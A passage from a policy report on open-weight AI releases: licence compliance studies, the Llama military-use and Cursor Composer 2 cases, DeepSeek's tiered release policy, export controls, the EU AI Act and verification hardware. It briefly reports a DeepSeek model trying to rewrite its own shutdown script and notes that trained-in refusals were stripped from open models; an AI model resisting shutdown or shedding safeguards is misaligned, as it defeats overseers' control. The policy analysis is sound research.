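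Critics see a commercial motive. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has said extra scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. Anthropic would gain if fewer people could download a rival to its products. Many of the letter's signatories build, host or sell computers for open-weight models, so they would gain from wider access. Mishcon de Reya considers Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible, but expects restrictions to favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers.

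Amodei acknowledges that tests would have to be global, including China, to be effective. An American law could stop an American company from publishing a model that failed, but Moonshot could still release the next version of Kimi from Beijing. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons made with AI, since an epidemic would threaten it too.

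## Have licence conditions on released weights been followed?

Judging by what they publish, people often ignore licence conditions on released weights. Some developers license their weights on terms that forbid harmful uses, require credit or make large companies negotiate. People who build applications on these models usually leave the terms out of their documentation. Compliance seems better among companies that the developer can identify and that want the developer's cooperation.

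### Three families of conditional licence

Many developers write an acceptable use policy, a list of things people may not do with a model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes policies that form part of a licence from those that developers publish separately. The Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) contain their use policies. BigScience, a research collaboration, published early examples of these licences in 2022, including one for its language model BLOOM.

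A RAIL licence gives the broad permissions of an open source licence but forbids listed uses, such as surveillance or generating misinformation. People who build on the model may license their own code as they like, but they have to include the original terms so that the bans also apply to the next user. This works like a reciprocal licence, except that it requires people to pass on the bans instead of source files.

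Meta's licence for its Llama models also includes a use policy. A company that already had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model has to ask Meta for a separate licence. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a technical survey, summarises the other duties. Anyone who passes the model on has to include the licence, keep a notice file and display the words "Built with Llama". Anyone who uses Llama or its outputs to train another model and distributes that model has to begin its name with "Llama".

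Meta also does not license the Llama 4 models that handle images as well as text to people or companies based in the European Union, though Europeans may use finished products that contain the models. The Open Source Initiative says that Llama's terms do not meet its definition of open source. Other developers have still borrowed these terms. For example, the licence that the Chinese developer MiniMax published on Hugging Face requires the words "Built with MiniMax AI" and model names that begin with "MiniMax".

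Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the MIT licence with one addition, which required any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to "prominently display" the model's name. The licence for Kimi K3, released a year later, keeps this rule and adds the separate agreement for large hosting companies. Under the text on Hugging Face, neither condition applies to internal use or to anyone who gets the model through Moonshot's own products or its "certified inference partners", hosting companies it has approved. The programmer Willison (2026) noted on his blog that Moonshot no longer calls the licence "modified MIT" and describes the model as open-weight, not open source.

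| Kind of condition | RAIL | Llama | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep notices | Include the original terms | Enclose the licence, display "Built with Llama" and name new models after it | Include the notice; very large products display the model's name |
| Share changes | No, but pass on the bans | No | No |
| Report to the licensor | No | No | No |
| Avoid certain uses | Listed purposes | Listed purposes, very large companies and, for some models, the EU | Large hosting companies need an agreement |
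| Qualify before access | No | A click to accept on Meta's official pages | No |

Unlike the reciprocal hardware licences, none of the three requires people to publish their improvements.

### What developers choose

Most developers attach no such conditions. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026 and found 61.4 per cent under permissive licences, chiefly Apache 2.0 (223 models) and MIT (63). Another 17.8 per cent had custom licences with a built-in use policy, such as those of Llama, RAIL and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A further 3.4 per cent were Google's Gemma models, whose documentation mentions a separate use policy. Fifteen per cent had no declared licence. The remaining dozen or so models had other licences, including modified MIT licences.

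The permissive group includes Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 19.2 per cent of the sample. Alibaba has published a usage policy for them, but neither the licences nor the model cards (the descriptions that accompany each model) refer to it, so somebody who downloads Qwen may never learn of it. Chae and colleagues argue that the policy also conflicts with Apache 2.0, which grants broad rights, lists the conditions for passing the work on and does not allow for bans on particular uses. A developer that chooses Apache 2.0 because users like it can't easily withdraw some of its permissions in a separate policy.

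A larger count gives similar proportions. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, sorted the licences of about 605,000 models that had a licence label in April 2025. Permissive licences accounted for 62.8 per cent, and licences written for AI, such as RAIL and Llama's, for 19.0 per cent. Only 0.6 per cent were strongly reciprocal licences such as the GPL. Developers have therefore rarely used the kind of condition that CERN spent years refining, and there is little direct evidence of how it would work on weights.

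These counts treat small, old models the same as new ones near the frontier. Restrictive terms are more common among prominent models, and applied to half of the downloadable ones in RedMonk's survey.

### What happens to the terms in applications

Jewitt's group, at Queen's University in Canada, has published three studies of whether people who reuse a model keep its licence terms. For the 2025 study, the researchers picked about 9,000 popular models and searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, for Python programs that named them. They analysed each program's structure to check that it loaded the model rather than just mentioning it in a comment. Then they scanned the licence and notice files that came with each one.

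They found 362,424 links between a model and an application, and judged that 35.5 per cent of these broke the model's terms. In 85 per cent of the breaches, somebody put a permissive licence on an application that used a model with an AI licence. Only 0.4 per cent of the applications built on such models kept the AI licence's terms.

The rate depends heavily on what counts as a breach. When Jewitt and colleagues applied the compatibility rules behind the European Commission's licensing tool to the same stage, the rate fell to 3.2 per cent. They think that figure is too low because the Commission's rules were written for ordinary software and do not account for AI licences.

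The higher figure may be an overestimate, however. An application often contains only a line of code that fetches the weights from Hugging Face, not the weights themselves. The MIT label on the application then covers the programmer's own code, and users download the weights from a page that still shows the original licence. Whether the programmer has to repeat the terms depends on the licence's wording. MiniMax's licence covers any product or service that "uses" its model, but a duty that applies only to people who distribute the weights might not bind this programmer.

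Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, followed licences over a longer route, tracing 232,270 chains from a dataset to a model trained on it and then to an application. Where every item had a recognisable licence, only 4.2 per cent of the steps from model to application kept an AI licence. StarCoder, a model that writes code, has an AI licence, but 314 of the 321 applications with a recognisable licence had dropped it. The 4.2 per cent is higher than the 0.4 per cent in the earlier study, but the samples differ too much to show an improvement.

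Permissive licences had a far higher survival rate from dataset to application, at 95.1 per cent, but this is weak evidence that people comply with them. About nine in ten of the licences the group found on GitHub in 2025 were permissive, so an application's licence will usually match that of a permissive dataset even if the programmer has never looked at the dataset's terms.

A better test is whether people keep the licence text and the copyright notice, as permissive licences require. This is the easiest condition to meet, and hardly anybody objects to it. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that 95.8 per cent of 4,077 models labelled as permissive were published without the licence text, so users had no copy to pass on. Among models that came with both the text and a proper notice, the notice was kept in only 121 of 2,104 links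 to applications, or 5.75 per cent.

Carelessness is a more likely explanation than defiance. Of the applications in the same study, 74.2 per cent had a complete licence text and a copyright notice of their own. GitHub projects conventionally have a licence file at the top of their list of files. On Hugging Face, publishers usually state the licence in the model's description, and many don't add a licence file. The researchers in the 2025 study also found that choosing a different licence for the application would have resolved 86.4 per cent of the conflicts, so most programmers could have complied without giving up the model.

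Results for reciprocal licences such as the GPL support this explanation. *Don't Trust the Label* found that they were kept in 39 per cent of the steps from model to application, roughly nine times the rate for AI licences. Jewitt and colleagues point out that programmers have had tools for handling reciprocal licences for decades, including programs that warn of conflicts. No equivalent tool tracks a licence from Hugging Face to GitHub. Some of the licences may match by coincidence, though, since a programmer might have chosen the GPL anyway.

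All three studies cover popular models and public code, and the two from 2026 include only models whose publishers name their training data, a condition that about 7 per cent of models on Hugging Face meet. The studies also examine licence documents rather than how people use the models. An application that omits StarCoder's terms may be harmless, and a surveillance product could include a RAIL licence in full. Missing terms still matter, because people who never see a ban can comply with it only by chance.

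### Military use of Llama in China

The best-known reported breach of a use restriction involves Meta's Llama. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an early Llama model to answer military questions. Reporters learned of it from papers the researchers had published. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company said any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised.

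Meta could do little else, because it could not withdraw the weights. A lawsuit would have been difficult, since it was doubtful whether copyright protects weights and the defendant was in China. Meta does not appear to have sued. A few days after the report, it announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama, so the general ban on military use then applied only to those Meta had not exempted.

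Özcan and colleagues, who call the case alleged, cite it to show that licence terms are often hard to enforce. It is weaker evidence that the release did much harm, because a research paper does not show that the army got a useful system. The case does show how little chance Meta had of detecting the use. The researchers had described their work in public, but a military unit that kept quiet would probably have escaped notice.

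### The model beneath Composer 2

A dispute in March 2026 was about credit rather than harm. On 19 March Cursor, an American company that sells an AI coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 and presented it as its own. The announcement did not mention that Cursor had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot.

A developer who posts as Fynn discovered this within hours, according to VentureBeat. He routed the traffic between Cursor's software and its servers through a program on his computer, which let him read the requests. One of them contained the model's internal name, which included "kimi-k2p5-rl". Fynn posted the result on X, where it drew 2.6 million views.

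Kimi K2.5 came under a modified MIT licence that included the rule about displaying the model's name. The newsletter Natural 20 put Cursor's revenue at a reported $2 billion a year, or about $167 million a month, which is more than eight times the licence's revenue threshold.

Cursor confirmed the connection the same day. Its co-founder Aman Sanger admitted that "it was a miss to not mention the Kimi base" (eWeek, *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*). A Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi base, and the rest into Cursor's own training. The licence makes no exception for such further training, because its display rule also covers derivative works.

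In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said it was proud that Kimi had provided the foundation. It added that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, as part of an "authorized commercial partnership".

That statement does not settle whether Cursor had broken the licence. The agreement with Fireworks may have replaced the duty to display the name, or Moonshot may have chosen not to dispute the matter with a large customer. VentureBeat concluded only that Cursor may not originally have met the requirement. Under the licence for Kimi K3, issued four months later, a company in Cursor's position would not have to display the name if Fireworks were one of Moonshot's certified partners.

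Fynn's discovery also depended on a mistake by Cursor, which had blocked this kind of interception in its previous model and quickly blocked it again. If Cursor had kept the block in place or renamed the model, outsiders might still not know. The chance of being caught was modest even for a famous product with many technically skilled users.

Cursor had reasons to keep quiet about its Chinese base model. VentureBeat suggests that investors valued the company at nearly $30 billion partly because they saw it as an AI research company, and that a Chinese base model was sensitive for American customers. Politics has since affected Cursor's choice of models more than the licence did. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Cursor, by then owned by SpaceX, told two US House committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight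 models because of geopolitical risk.

### The case for unenforced terms

Defenders of conditional licences can accept most of this evidence and still hold that, even if a licence will not stop a determined attacker, it influences enough other people to be worth writing. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that lawsuits are difficult because breaches are hard to detect and the parties may be in different countries. They argue that use policies can still create shared expectations, which users can support by reporting violations and placing more trust in developers with a good record.

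Cursor's quick admission fits this argument. A stranger pointed out the omission, a large audience agreed that Cursor should have given credit, and the company promised to name its base model next time, though nobody had sued or threatened to.

Hardware designers have long relied on this kind of pressure instead of the courts, and it worked for White Rabbit, some of whose users returned improvements they could have kept to themselves. But conditions were favourable, because the project had only a handful of manufacturers and CERN was one of their customers. Cursor was in a similar position, since it had a valuable reputation and a supplier it wanted to keep. The programmers who dropped StarCoder's terms had mostly downloaded a file without dealing with anyone, and no one was likely to check their notices.

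Hardware designers also rejected bans on particular uses, so hardware offers no example of a community enforcing such a ban informally. The Composer 2 case is not an example either, because it was about credit. A norm against misuse would have to influence people who do not share it. Hugging Face hosts thousands of models that people have deliberately trained to lack safeguards, which suggests that many people do not share the norm.

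The argument is stronger for companies with money and a public business. The technology blog Interconnected calls the revenue threshold in Kimi K3's hosting clause "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. These companies advertise the models they offer, so Moonshot can check their price lists. Willison noted that when Moonshot released the weights on 27 July 2026, the marketplace OpenRouter already listed seven providers, most of them at the same price as Moonshot. Interconnected reports that Moonshot was getting signed agreements from American companies, though the matching prices do not prove that these seven providers had signed.

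It is unclear why companies sign, given that Moonshot may have no copyright in the weights. A lawsuit would be expensive even for a company that expected to win. A host might also want early access to the next model, or technical help running a model this large. The licence's main effect may be that companies know whom to call and roughly what Moonshot expects.

Once a company has signed a contract, the developer can ask for more than the public licence requires. The data company Databricks forbids its customers to remove notices and attribution, or to use Kimi models or their outputs to develop competing AI systems. Kimi K3's public licence does not ban developing competing systems. Databricks' restrictions bind customers by contract, because they must accept its terms to use the service.

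These agreements carry a risk for Moonshot, because the US government could cut off the income it gets from American hosts under them. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who doubts that courts would let the government prohibit the use of freely downloaded weights, since downloading them may count as receiving information. A contract with a Chinese company is much easier to restrict. The government could block it as a transaction that threatens national security, or put Moonshot on a sanctions list.

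The licence terms that have worked best are about payment, and the companies that comply with them want something from the developer. A ban on fraud or weapons is aimed at users who want nothing more from the developer once they have the file. Jewitt and colleagues tell rights holders that "a restrictive license is not enforcement", and advise those who need compliance to add a contract or control access to the model.

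## What can impose conditions on a release when a licence cannot?

A developer that doubts its licence can impose conditions earlier, while it still holds the only copy of the weights. It can withhold them, publish them in stages or give them only to people it has checked. Governments can also restrict a release, without needing copyright in the weights or the agreement of the people they restrict. All of these measures can fail, usually because they do not apply to some other developer, country or user.

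### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek, which releases its weights mainly under the MIT licence, issued a 12-page policy on 3 December 2026. In it, the company reaffirmed its commitment to open weights, but ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek will now approve hosted services and open-weight releases separately. It may therefore approve a model as a hosted service but not release its weights.

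The document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by the next day, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article from the Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网) that relies on copies other people had saved. It is unclear whether DeepSeek has dropped the policy or is revising it.

Under the policy, DeepSeek tests each model in four fields: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, large-scale manipulation, and loss of human control. It compares the results field by field with those of the strongest open-weight models and the leading closed ones, because a model with an unremarkable average score could still be among the most dangerous in one field.

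| Tier | Result in a field | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above that model, but below the leading closed ones | A red-line analysis, precautions, tests without the hosted service's filters, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Level with or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and the committee's approval |

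A red line is a level of danger that a developer decides in advance not to accept. The safety margin is the distance between that line and the risk that remains after precautions. DeepSeek refers to red lines from a framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. The framework defines each red line by who might cause the harm, what the model would enable them to do and where it runs.

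DeepSeek tests a model without its server-side filters because people who download the weights do not get the filters. In a November evaluation by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12 per cent of the time with the filters on and 40 per cent without them. But turning off the filters leaves in place the refusals trained into the weights, and the Waterloo researchers defeated such refusals in every open model they tested. Unless DeepSeek also tries to train the refusals away, it will underestimate what a determined user can do.

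According to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), the most detailed account of the policy, DeepSeek's record of each danger will include its severity, likelihood and uncertainty, as well as how much the release adds to it, both alone and together with other releases. Recording the combined effect should catch the case in which ten releases each add a little risk.

The tiers could miss that case. L1 covers any model weaker than the strongest open-weight one, so if Moonshot published a more dangerous model tomorrow, a DeepSeek model could drop from L2 to L1 unchanged. Releasing the DeepSeek model would then add less harm, since criminals could already use Moonshot's. But if every developer used this rule, the least careful one would set the standard for all.

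DeepSeek applies the policy only to itself. ChinaTechNews points out that the company relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full analyses of safety margins. The ethics committee has at least seven members from DeepSeek's management, safety, legal, product and other teams, though it can invite outside experts. DeepSeek does require a model's evaluators to work independently of those who release it. It also promises to summarise the results and give its reasons for publishing in each model's documentation, but outsiders could check those reasons only after the weights were released.

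刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts that companies will keep self-imposed promises when safety conflicts with commercial interest. If the committee ever refuses a release, that will be better evidence of DeepSeek's commitment than the policy is.

According to 程, DeepSeek still intends its licences and acceptable use terms to cover all four kinds of harm. The MIT licence it uses forbids none of them, so DeepSeek would have to change its licence or put the bans in a separate document. Alibaba put its policy for Qwen in a separate document, where few users would see it.

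### What other developers have promised

The idea of red lines goes back at least to May 2024, when companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The British and South Korean governments designed the commitments to make companies identify dangerous abilities in advance and plan what to do if a model acquired them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, thought such promises could grow into an informal international consensus, but did not see them as a replacement for regulation.

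Alibaba and Tencent have chosen to change their models instead of withholding them. 观察者网 reports that both companies will reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, to make open-weight releases safer. If they succeed, the protection will be part of the weights that users download. But users may be able to restore the ability with further training, and a model that is worse at attacking systems may also be worse at helping defenders find flaws.

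Developers can also act before they have any weights to release. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to allow more time for safety work, and OpenAI said it had paused training of an internal model to meet its safety standards. These companies keep their weights private, so their decisions do not show what an open-weight developer would do under the same pressure.

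### Access on application

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, is the best-known case of gated weights. In November 2024 the company published the code but gave the weights only to academic researchers who applied for them. Applicants must agree not to use the model commercially or pass the weights on. This creates a contract between the developer and every authorised user, which an ordinary open-weight release does not.

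AlphaFold 3's terms, like any contract, would not bind strangers who downloaded a leaked copy of the weights. People can also use a different model, because in the same month researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1, which has similar abilities, under the permissive MIT licence. The terms therefore control who may use Google's weights but have little effect on who can predict protein structures.

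Anthropic kept more control in Project Glasswing. In April 2026 it gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, so that they could secure their software. Because Anthropic did not give them the weights, it could monitor how they used the model and end their access. Restricting access in this way fails if somebody steals the weights or an account, or if another developer offers the same ability to everyone.

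R Street, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, emphasises the second possibility. In *Model Panic*, it asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only determines "who can use it easily". It treats Mythos as a test and concludes that the restriction did not hold for long.

A temporary gate can still help, although that is a fair criticism of any claim that a gate is permanent. Epoch AI estimated in June that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, although its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports a July estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Organisations in Glasswing could use those months to repair their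 most important software, but the delay would do little for the many smaller organisations outside the programme that could not start early.

### Staged release

In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step and can stop if something goes wrong. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model that it thought people might use to write disinformation. It published a small version in February, two larger ones in May and August, and the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November. Two Brown University graduates had already published their own version of the full model in August.

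The stages can also differ in the kind of access they give. Mistral's hosted preview of Large 4 was one such stage, though Mistral used it mainly to improve the model. DeepSeek would consider phased release for models in its L2 tier. Özcan and colleagues propose a broader version, in which a developer must assess the risks and demonstrate safety before each increase in openness.

A hosted stage provides evidence about how people misuse a model when the developer can see them, but less about people who would wait for the weights to avoid being seen. Releasing the weights is also the only stage the developer cannot reverse. A short preview is therefore most useful if the developer has decided beforehand what result would make it cancel the release.

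### American export controls

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) opens with this episode. The episode shows how quickly a government can stop a hosted service, although lawyers have questioned whether using a hosted model counts as an export.

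The Commerce Department usually exempts published information from export controls, which makes published weights harder to control. In January 2025 the department introduced controls on the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but left out models whose weights were public. It announced in May that it would rescind the rule. Under an exemption like this, a company might need permission to send secret weights to a foreign customer but not to post them publicly.

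The government could remove the exemption for dangerous weights, as it did for gun files. The rule would have to apply when the weights are published, and it would bind only people under American jurisdiction. Khawam argues that export controls can still work at the right "chokepoints". Processors are one possible chokepoint, because training a frontier model takes thousands of them and a government can count shipments more easily than downloads.

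American chip controls, however, may have slowed Chinese developers while also giving them a reason to publish their models. *Two Loops* (USCC, 2026), a report from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes a country that cannot freely buy advanced chips and has organised its AI industry around open development. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) likewise interprets China's support for open weights as a way to offset its shortage of computing power.

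In July 2026, after Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, reports suggested that some American officials also wanted to ban US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Such a ban would apply to users after release. It could work against a bank or a cloud provider, which has auditors and customers, but hardly against somebody running a downloaded file at home. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether the government could implement a ban at all. Cursor's promise to look at phasing out Chinese models suggests that large companies may respond to political pressure without a ban.

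### Would the First Amendment allow it?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, and courts are especially suspicious of rules that require people to get permission before they publish. A rule requiring a licence to release open weights would fall into this category if weights counted as speech.

The closest precedent concerns encryption. In the 1990s the US government required an export licence for encryption software, even when a researcher wanted to post it online. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the requirement was an unlawful restraint on his speech. The court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court decided again.

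Bernstein's case helps developers less than it seems to. The panel considered source code, which programmers use to exchange ideas, not weights. In a 2001 case about a program for unlocking DVDs, the Second Circuit accepted that code is speech but still upheld an order against posting the program, because the order targeted what the program did. The Third Circuit's test in the gun-file case is even less favourable to developers.

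A ban on downloading Chinese weights would also be open to challenge under the right to receive information, which is the basis of Harrell's doubts. In Lamont v Postmaster General (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office for communist literature sent from abroad. A court might apply the same principle to a file from Beijing, or it might decide that a company downloading Kimi K3 is only getting a tool for work, not receiving information. A ban on selling access to the model, or on using it in government systems, would be easier to defend than a ban on possessing the file.

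### The European Union's exemption

The EU's AI Act gives developers of general-purpose models an incentive to meet the conditions of its open source exemption. If a model qualifies, its developer avoids some paperwork, such as detailed technical documentation for regulators, but still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a developer loses the exemption by limiting a model to research or non-commercial use, forbidding people to pass it on, restricting use above a certain number of users, or requiring a separate commercial licence for particular uses. Meta's threshold of 700 million users falls into the third group, and Mistral's hosting clause into the fourth. A developer may still require credit and require people to share on the same or comparable terms.

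The Commission allows a licence to restrict uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the restriction is proportionate and does not discriminate. A narrow ban on building biological weapons could pass this test, although it would fail the Open Source Definition. A long list of forbidden purposes, like those in some RAIL licences, is less certain to pass the Commission's test.

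The choice of licence makes little difference for the largest models, because models with "systemic risk" get no exemption. The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Training Mistral's Large 4 used roughly 2 × 10¹⁰ processor-seconds. It would have reached the threshold if each processor averaged 5 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, a plausible rate for recent Nvidia hardware.

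The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. The Commission can fine developers that do not comply and require them to withdraw or recall a model. Recalling open weights would remove only the official download page. The Act applies only to models on the EU market, and a developer can exclude Europeans in its licence, as Meta did with some Llama 4 models.

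### China's position

China's leaders have encouraged open weights while preparing to restrict them. On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Nine days earlier, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The options included barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington security policy think tank.

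Cheung and Wang expect a three-tier system in which developers would release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review and keep the most sensitive ones inside China. These tiers resemble DeepSeek's, but the government would apply them and would also use them to protect national secrets and China's technical lead.

China's government published a draft on 16 October that would add 23 AI technologies to its export control list. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that the draft would prohibit exporting the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data. Companies could still export restricted technologies if they followed the rules. Among AI tools for cyberattack and defence, the draft would prohibit exporting those that generate malicious code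 and restrict the export of those that discover vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that companies have had to register some transfers in advance since the day the draft was published.

According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), China's draft would control the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through an API, which lets a customer's software use a hosted model. American practice is almost the reverse. The Commerce Department treated foreigners' use of a hosted Claude model as an export, while its general rules exempt published files.

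The Chinese approach suits the problem of recall better, because a company can end API access later. It is unclear how the final rules would treat a file that a company posts publicly, but CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights* describes a possible shift away from Beijing's long-standing support for open-weight models. If that happens, China, which publishes most of the strongest open-weight models, may start to withhold its best ones.

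### Before and after release

| Instrument | Who applies it | When | Against whom | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Developer | After release | Anyone with the file | Users ignore it, and the developer may have no right to enforce |
| Release policy | Developer | Before release | Itself | It changes its mind, or a rival publishes |
| Gated weights | Developer | Before each handover | Applicants | A recipient leaks the file |
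| Hosted access | Developer | Throughout use | Account holders | Somebody steals the weights or an account |
| Staged release | Developer | Before each stage | Users not yet admitted | The last stage is irreversible |
| Export control | Government | Before a transfer | Developers it can punish | Foreign developers publish, or the rules exempt public files |
| Ban on use | Government | After release | Mainly businesses | Private users keep their copies |
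| EU AI Act | European Commission | Before release and afterwards | Developers on the EU market | Copies stay in use after a recall |

Acting before release avoids the need to find thousands of anonymous users, but it requires every developer able to build a dangerous model to hold it back. Suppose there are ten such developers, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that all ten do is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. Real developers influence one another, so the figure is only an illustration, but a policy that usually works at each company could easily fail across the industry. A common rule would help, which is why Amodei wants tests that include China.

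### Competition, sovereignty and enforcement

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that penalising open-weight models would favour companies with closed models and leave other countries to lead in open ones. Regulators can partly answer this objection by setting the same limit on dangerous abilities for everyone and exempting weak models, as DeepSeek does with L1. Open developers would still be at some disadvantage, since only closed developers can rely on filters to stay within the limit. But this is because developers lose control of a model when they publish its weights, and a rule that didn't account for that would favour the riskier method. Hedlin suggests that the United States should also make safer open-weight models a national priority. That would give businesses an alternative to Chinese models, though criminals could still choose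 the less safe ones.

Governments outside the United States and China also worry that a foreign company or its government could turn off a hosted model they depend on, as Anthropic's customers found in June 2026. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) reports that three providers handle roughly 88 per cent of the AI that American companies use through APIs, and recommends open weights as infrastructure that a country can own. The article's author works for Reflection, which develops open-weight models, but the June shutdown is independent evidence for the argument.

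Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, replies that free Chinese weights can also create dependency, because Chinese companies give away the model and sell the technology around it. Sharma compares this to Huawei's sale of telephone networks abroad. This dependency is less urgent than dependency on a hosted model, which may stop working the same day a government quarrels with Beijing. A ministry that has downloaded Kimi K3 can keep running it, but it could lose access to the next version, and China's draft export controls make that more likely. Gated access could meet some of this concern if developers gave weights to trusted governments under contract, though the weights could then be stolen from more places.

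The objection that determined people will get the weights anyway is probably true of foreign intelligence services, whichever of these instruments is used. It is less true of amateurs, who rely on public download pages, hosting companies and versions that somebody else has already stripped of safeguards. A government can put pressure on the download pages and hosting companies because they are businesses it can locate. It would have to act quickly, since a popular model can have thousands of copies within a day.

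## Would CERN-style terms suit designs that make AI safer?

A developer that worries about misuse wants to limit who gets its weights, but the designer of a security chip usually wants many companies to use the design and outsiders to check it. The same goes for designers of hardware that would verify how companies use AI chips, and of devices that monitor a data centre's traffic. CERN wrote its licence for people who want to share hardware in this way, but the best-known designs of this kind use other licences.

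### Which designs are public

OpenTitan is an open design for a "root of trust", a small chip that checks that a computer runs only authorised software. According to Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026), Chromebooks with the chip went on sale this year, and Google also planned to install it in its data centres. A British non-profit, lowRISC, maintains the design under the Apache 2.0 licence. OpenTitan's *Frequently Asked Questions* point out that this licence lets companies manufacture modified versions without publishing their additions.

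Caliptra does a similar job as a block inside a larger chip, such as a processor that runs AI models. It gives the chip an identity, records what software the chip started with and lets the chip prove this to others. CHIPS Alliance (2025), the industry group that hosts the project, names Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and AMD as partners. The partners publish the specification, the chip design and the firmware. ABI Research's *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks* lists the licence as Apache 2.0.

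Hardware for verifying AI use is at an earlier stage. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which would monitor everything that goes in and out. It could certify that a company had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computing, without revealing anything else about the model. It could also block computations that broke an agreed rule. Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open source because rival states would have to trust the device.

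Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, specify a monitor for the links between a data centre and the outside world. It would compute hashes, or short fingerprints, of all the data that crosses those links and send only the hashes to an inspector, while the operator kept the data. The inspector could later pick a hash and have a secure facility check the data behind it. Nobody has tested the complete device, but Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

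| Design | What is public | Licence | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTitan | Chip design, software and tests | Apache 2.0 | On sale in Chromebooks |
| Caliptra | Specification, chip design and firmware | Apache 2.0 | Version 2.1 of the design came out in October 2025 |
| *Fides* | Software that simulates a traffic monitor | MIT | Simulation only |
| Guarantee processor | Reports on the concept | – | Proposal |
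| Data centre monitor | Specification | – | Proposal |

The three projects with files to license all chose permissive software licences.

### What a reciprocal licence would add

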